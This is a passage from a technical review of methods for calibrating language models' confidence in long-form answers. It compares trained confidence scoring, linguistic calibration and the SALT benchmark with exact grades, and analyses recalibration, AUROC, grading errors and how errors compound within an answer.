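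Zhang and colleagues trained on WildHallu and tested on held-out WildHallu entities, Bios, and a version of PopQA that asks for long answers. In the table below, every method scored the same texts generated by Llama-3-8B. LUQ, an earlier method, measures how well sampled texts agree. Each cell gives a version of ECE for partial grades, then the rank correlation between confidence and factuality.

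| Method | WildHallu | Bios | PopQA, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated score | 0.060 / 0.09 | 0.241 / 0.01 | 0.237 / 0.05 |
| LUQ | 0.215 / 0.57 | 0.295 / 0.64 | 0.232 / 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned probability of "true" | 0.195 / 0.48 | 0.217 / 0.40 | 0.120 / 0.42 |
| Imitation of correctly scored texts | 0.152 / 0.51 | 0.258 / 0.56 | 0.259 / 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.025 / 0.57 | 0.042 / 0.65 | 0.062 / 0.63 |
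| Preference optimization | 0.050 / 0.60 | 0.073 / 0.66 | 0.017 / 0.63 |

Both new methods greatly reduce calibration error, and most of the improvement carries over to Bios and PopQA. But they rank sentences only about as well as LUQ does. Nearly all of the difference from LUQ is in the level of the scores, which an ordinary recalibration map corrects. Zhang and colleagues didn't fit such a map to LUQ's scores on the WildHallu training data, so it isn't clear how much of the calibration advantage would remain if they had. The trained model is also about 20 times as fast as LUQ.

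The original model's ECE on WildHallu is also low, at 0.060, but this means little because the model's confidence has a correlation of only 0.09 with factuality. On Bios, where its ECE was 0.241, the correlation is practically zero.

The transfer is real, but it is between fairly similar tasks. All three datasets ask for descriptions of entities, and GPT-4o graded all of them. On 312 WildHallu sentences, its grades had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those of two people, compared with 0.91 between the two people.

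One of the additional tests is relevant to dependence between sentences. By default, the model scores each sentence with its scores for earlier sentences in context. When Zhang and colleagues hid those scores, the correlation on WildHallu fell from 0.57 to 0.43 with reinforcement learning and from 0.60 to 0.52 with preference optimization. They suggest that earlier scores serve as an anchor. The drop may also come from the change of format, since the model was trained with the earlier scores included.

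### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

An earlier approach evaluates the text without splitting it into claims. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to express confidence within its prose, with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of". To evaluate the text, they gave readers a related question with a known answer and had them use the text to assign probabilities to the possible answers. The text counts as well calibrated if the readers' probabilities are well calibrated.

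A text about a painter may give a 60% chance that she was born in Lyon. A reader who is asked for her birthplace should then give Lyon a probability of about 60%, and about 60% of the many forecasts made at that level should be right. Training rewards texts that lead to good forecasts.

Evaluating a long text through short-answer questions about its claims makes grading much easier, but claims nobody asks about don't get a grade. The trained version of Llama 2 7B was better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy alone, and the advantage carried over to scientific and biomedical questions. This is encouraging evidence of transfer between subjects, though it depends on questions that each ask about one checkable point.

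Zhang and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because confidence expressed in phrases is hard to compare automatically with numerical scores.

### Long answers with exact grades

In all of these studies, errors in splitting answers into claims and checking those claims could account for part of the measured miscalibration. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) removes both sources of error with SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), a benchmark of tasks for which a program can generate the one correct answer in full.

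| Task | What the model has to write | Answers | Average units per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 148 | 13 |
| First-order logic | Every variable whose truth value follows from a set of formulas | 400 | 21 |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 3 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix multiplied by every entry of another | 300 | 29 |
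| DNA translation | The complement of a DNA sequence (A for T, C for G, and so on) | 300 | 97 |
| Words collection | Every word of a given kind in a passage, such as colors, in order | 300 | 20 |

A unit is the smallest part of an answer with its own meaning, such as a matrix entry or a word, and is treated as a claim. The model puts its final answer between fixed markers, and a program splits that answer into units at commas or spaces, ignoring any reasoning before it. A unit is right only if it is identical to the unit at the same position in the correct answer. If the correct entry is 135, both 13 and −135 are wrong.

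The evaluation covered over 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models got 68.0% of the units right in the code task but only 37.8% in DNA translation, even though that task requires no knowledge beyond a rule for four letters. Matrix multiplication answers have only about three units each, so they are not really long-form.

### How the alignment of units affects the grades

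Comparing units by position removes the need for a judge, but a single omission can cause every later unit to be marked wrong. Suppose the correct list is "red blue green yellow" and the model writes "red green yellow". Only "red" is marked right, because the second word should be "blue" and the third should be "green".

Amit and colleagues also tried an alignment that allows gaps. It finds the longest sequence of units that appears in both lists in the same order, so all three words in the example match and "blue" is missing. Measured accuracy rose on every task, most clearly in first-order logic. They kept the strict version for their main results because a correct number in the wrong place makes a matrix wrong.

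That is reasonable for a matrix, but it makes the calibration results harder to interpret. In the color example, the model may be rightly confident that yellow comes after green, but strict alignment counts that confidence as a mistake. Some of the overconfidence in SALT may therefore come from models losing their place rather than from doubtful content.

### Recalibration along the length of an answer

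Amit and colleagues compared three ways of turning raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1. Two use no grades. One of these rescales the scores to fit the range, and the other standardizes them and applies the sigmoid function. The third, histogram binning with 5, 10 or 100 bins, is the only one that is recalibration in the usual sense. They fitted it separately for each model, task and style of prompt, and it had the lowest ECE.

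They then measured ECE at each position in the answer. The uncorrected average token probability had an ECE of about 0.2 near the beginning, which rose steadily to above 0.5 near the end. After binning, ECE was high at the start, then fell quickly and stayed much lower for most of the text.

A simple model reproduces both curves. Suppose raw confidence is always close to 1, while accuracy is 80% in the first fifth of the answer and 45% in the rest. Accuracy over the whole answer is then 52%, so a recalibration map fitted on all positions changes nearly every score to 0.52.

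| Part of the answer | Accuracy | Error of raw scores near 1 | Error after mapping to 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Remaining four-fifths | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

Real scores vary more than this, but the example suggests why the beginning of an answer remains a problem. The map is fitted to the average accuracy over the whole answer, and models are more accurate than that at the beginning. Separate maps for early and late units would probably help, much as QA-calibration uses separate maps for different groups of questions.

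This is the best evidence so far that recalibration can work on long output. The grades are exact, the answers often contain dozens of units, and the error stays low over most of their length. But the test was easy because the map was fitted and tested on units from the same model and task. The description of the split mentions only scores, so units from one answer may have ended up in both the fitting and test sets. With five or ten bins, such overlap should have little effect on the map itself, but it would make the test less independent than the number of units suggests.

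### Why correct and incorrect units are hard to separate

Again, the low ECE does not imply good discrimination. Amit and colleagues measured AUROC both over units pooled from all answers and within single answers. Within single answers, many models had an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.70, so their confidence scores give a user little help in finding which entries in a matrix are wrong.

Ranking worked better for whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, than for single units, possibly in part because lines differ in length. A longer row has more chances to contain an error, and the sum of its log-probabilities is also lower. This sum, which was the best score for ranking in the study, can therefore rank rows usefully without identifying any wrong entry.

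Binning made the ranking worse. Platt scaling with a positive slope, which Amit and colleagues didn't test, would have preserved the ranking, so the trade-off they describe between calibration and ranking isn't a general one.

Models trained to reason were much more accurate and had lower ECE than comparable models without that training, but they were worse at ranking their answers. The size of this loss is unclear because the paper's main text reports a 23.3% fall in AUROC, while its appendix reports a median fall of about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for prompting an ordinary model to reason, and 12% for both together.

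Reasoning models' better ECE seems to come entirely from making fewer errors. Once Amit and colleagues controlled for accuracy, reasoning models had no remaining advantage in calibration. Their ECE was an estimated 0.005 worse, with a 95% interval from −0.026 to 0.049.

In the paper's analysis of accuracy, ECE fell as accuracy rose among models that got fewer than 60% of the units right, then rose with accuracy above 60%. This V shape may come from the method. The map that standardizes scores would produce it by itself, because it centers confidence near 0.5 whatever the accuracy is. The paper doesn't state which map it used for this analysis, so the finding is hard to interpret.

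### How label errors change AUROC

Amit and colleagues also calculate how much exact grades matter. Random grading errors pull AUROC toward 0.5, as they do with an unreliable semantic-equivalence judge. If half the units are right, a share $\varepsilon$ of the grades is wrong and the true AUROC is $A$, the shift is about

$$\varepsilon\,|2A - 1|.$$

With 10% of the grades wrong, a perfect AUROC of 1 becomes 0.90, and 0.80 becomes 0.74, so the best scores lose the most.

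Errors that aren't random can do more damage. Suppose the highest-scoring answer is right but is graded wrong. It should raise AUROC by ranking above every wrong answer, but it lowers AUROC instead because it counts as a wrong answer ranked above every right one. Amit and colleagues show that the worst possible shift in AUROC is about $2\varepsilon$, or 0.20 when 10% of the grades are wrong, regardless of how good the score was to begin with.

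If grading errors are random, the AUROC in a claim-level study can be roughly corrected for them. Sample support had an AUROC of 0.831 on Llama's biographies, where about half the claims were true. If the 6.4% of grades that were wrong were random errors, the true AUROC would be about 0.88. But the checker and the confidence method may share a bias, such as the length bias Santilli and colleagues warned about, and then the measured AUROC could be too high instead.

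### Errors that lead to more errors

SALT also found that when about 15% of the earlier units in an answer were wrong, the next ones were right only about half the time. This dependence alone doesn't prove that errors cause further errors, because hard problems produce many errors anyway.

Amit and colleagues therefore edited the models' own answers in the DNA task. They replaced some right letters with wrong ones, or the reverse, and had the model write the next letter again. Adding errors lowered the chance of a right letter by 23 percentage points on average, and correcting errors raised it by 12. The proportion of errors in the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as the proportion in the last ten letters.

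The correct letter at each position depends only on the input, so the effect must come from how the model uses its own earlier output. The model may use what it has just written to find its place in the sequence. Answer length had a separate effect, but nearly all of it had appeared by about 67 letters.

Claims in a text can be dependent even when they are logically unrelated, so a reader who finds one error has good reason to trust the following claims less than their confidence scores suggest. A recalibration map that adjusts each score separately can't account for this.

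### From exact tasks to ordinary questions

SALT's tasks have three properties that make calibration easier and that a request for a biography lacks. Each task has one correct answer, and the task determines what belongs in that answer, so an omission counts as an error. The units also come straight from the model's output, so their token probabilities can be used without rewording the units or matching them to the text.

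Results on other benchmarks give limited evidence of how general the findings are. Amit and colleagues ranked confidence scores by how well they worked on lines in SALT and on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The two rankings correlated at 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. Agreement with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, was weak. These comparisons rank raw scores and don't test whether a recalibration map fitted on one task works on another. Neither AIME nor MMLU-Pro requires long prose answers.

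SALT tests recalibration on answers that need no human grades, and a fairly simple experiment would extend that test to ordinary writing. Researchers would fit a recalibration map on the claims from one set of biographies and test it on biographies of other people, with human grades for both sets. They would report AUROC within each text as well as ECE. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* provides most of what this experiment needs but leaves recalibration to later work.
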